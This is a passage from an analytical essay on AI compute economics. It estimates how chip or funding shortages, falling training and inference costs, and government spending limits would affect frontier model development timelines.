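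Another option is to train for longer. With 20% fewer chips, a three-month run would take 3.75 months, so the model would be about three weeks late instead of the 2.1 months given by the formula. With half the chips, the run would take six months. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, and it expects runs beyond about nine months to be a poor use of money. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, and developers will then have little room to extend them.

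### Developers that can pay from cash

These calculations concern one developer. A shortage at OpenAI would not delay the most capable AI models if Google or Meta trained similar ones on schedule. Both companies can still pay for most of their computing from operating cash flow.

Google and Meta also have chips they could move to training. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies owned about a third of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, but that their frontier AI divisions used only about half of those. The rest served cloud customers and recommended advertisements and posts. If Meta doubled its AI developers' chips without buying any, that would equal about five months of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Its advertising business would suffer, so it would probably move fewer. A shortage that affected only developers dependent on outside money might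 therefore do more to change which company leads than to slow the leader.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Developers also keep finding cheaper ways to get the same performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost 30 cents a question for OpenAI's o3 to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

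Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They also fell unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, barely changed for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Posted prices across the market, adjusted for the quality of the models, fell by about half each year. Roodman and Bye instead followed the cheapest model that could reach each score, which few customers may use. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's result considerably.

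Both studies measure the cost of running a finished model. A limit on training money depends on how quickly the cost of training falls, which is harder to measure:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the compute needed for a given performance fell two- to sixfold a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median fall of about tenfold a year, but individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold and the study itself calls the method quite unreliable.
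- *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three- to 60-fold from several studies.

A spending limit would weaken even if the computing needed to train a model to a given level fell only two- to sixfold a year, which is the more cautious range. The computing a dollar buys also grows about 1.49-fold a year, so the cost of training to that level would fall roughly three- to ninefold a year. If a government held developers to a tenth of what today's best training runs cost, they could match today's best models in one to two years. If training costs fell at the rate Roodman and Bye give for running costs, developers could do so in about 11 months.

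The government would have to keep lowering its limit to hold capability constant. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and better chips bring the fall in cost to about 4.5-fold. A limit of $1 billion a run would have to drop to about $220 million after one year, $50 million after two and $11 million after three. By then, many more companies could afford a run at today's level, and few of them would need a large loan or a foreign investor. *The Closing Window* makes the same argument about limits on training compute, and adds that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor.

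### Why the newest models may still need more money

Cheaper methods help developers match an existing model, but developers who want to build a better one usually combine these methods with more computing power. Spending on the largest training runs has therefore kept rising even as the cost of matching an older model has fallen.

A freeze on spending would slow this process considerably. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times more efficient each year, their combined effect grows fifteenfold a year, and a hundredfold gain takes about 1.7 years. With spending frozen, better chips and methods would still give about 4.5-fold growth a year, and the same gain would take about 3.1 years.

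The delay could be longer because some better methods depend on having more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A developer restricted to small runs would have gained much less from either. If future improvements work the same way, a spending limit would also slow the fall in training costs that makes the limit less effective over time.

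The newest models also cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that frontier models kept getting more expensive to run, even as the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, use more tokens per task. Developers run their models many times during training and testing, so a shortage of money would affect that work too.
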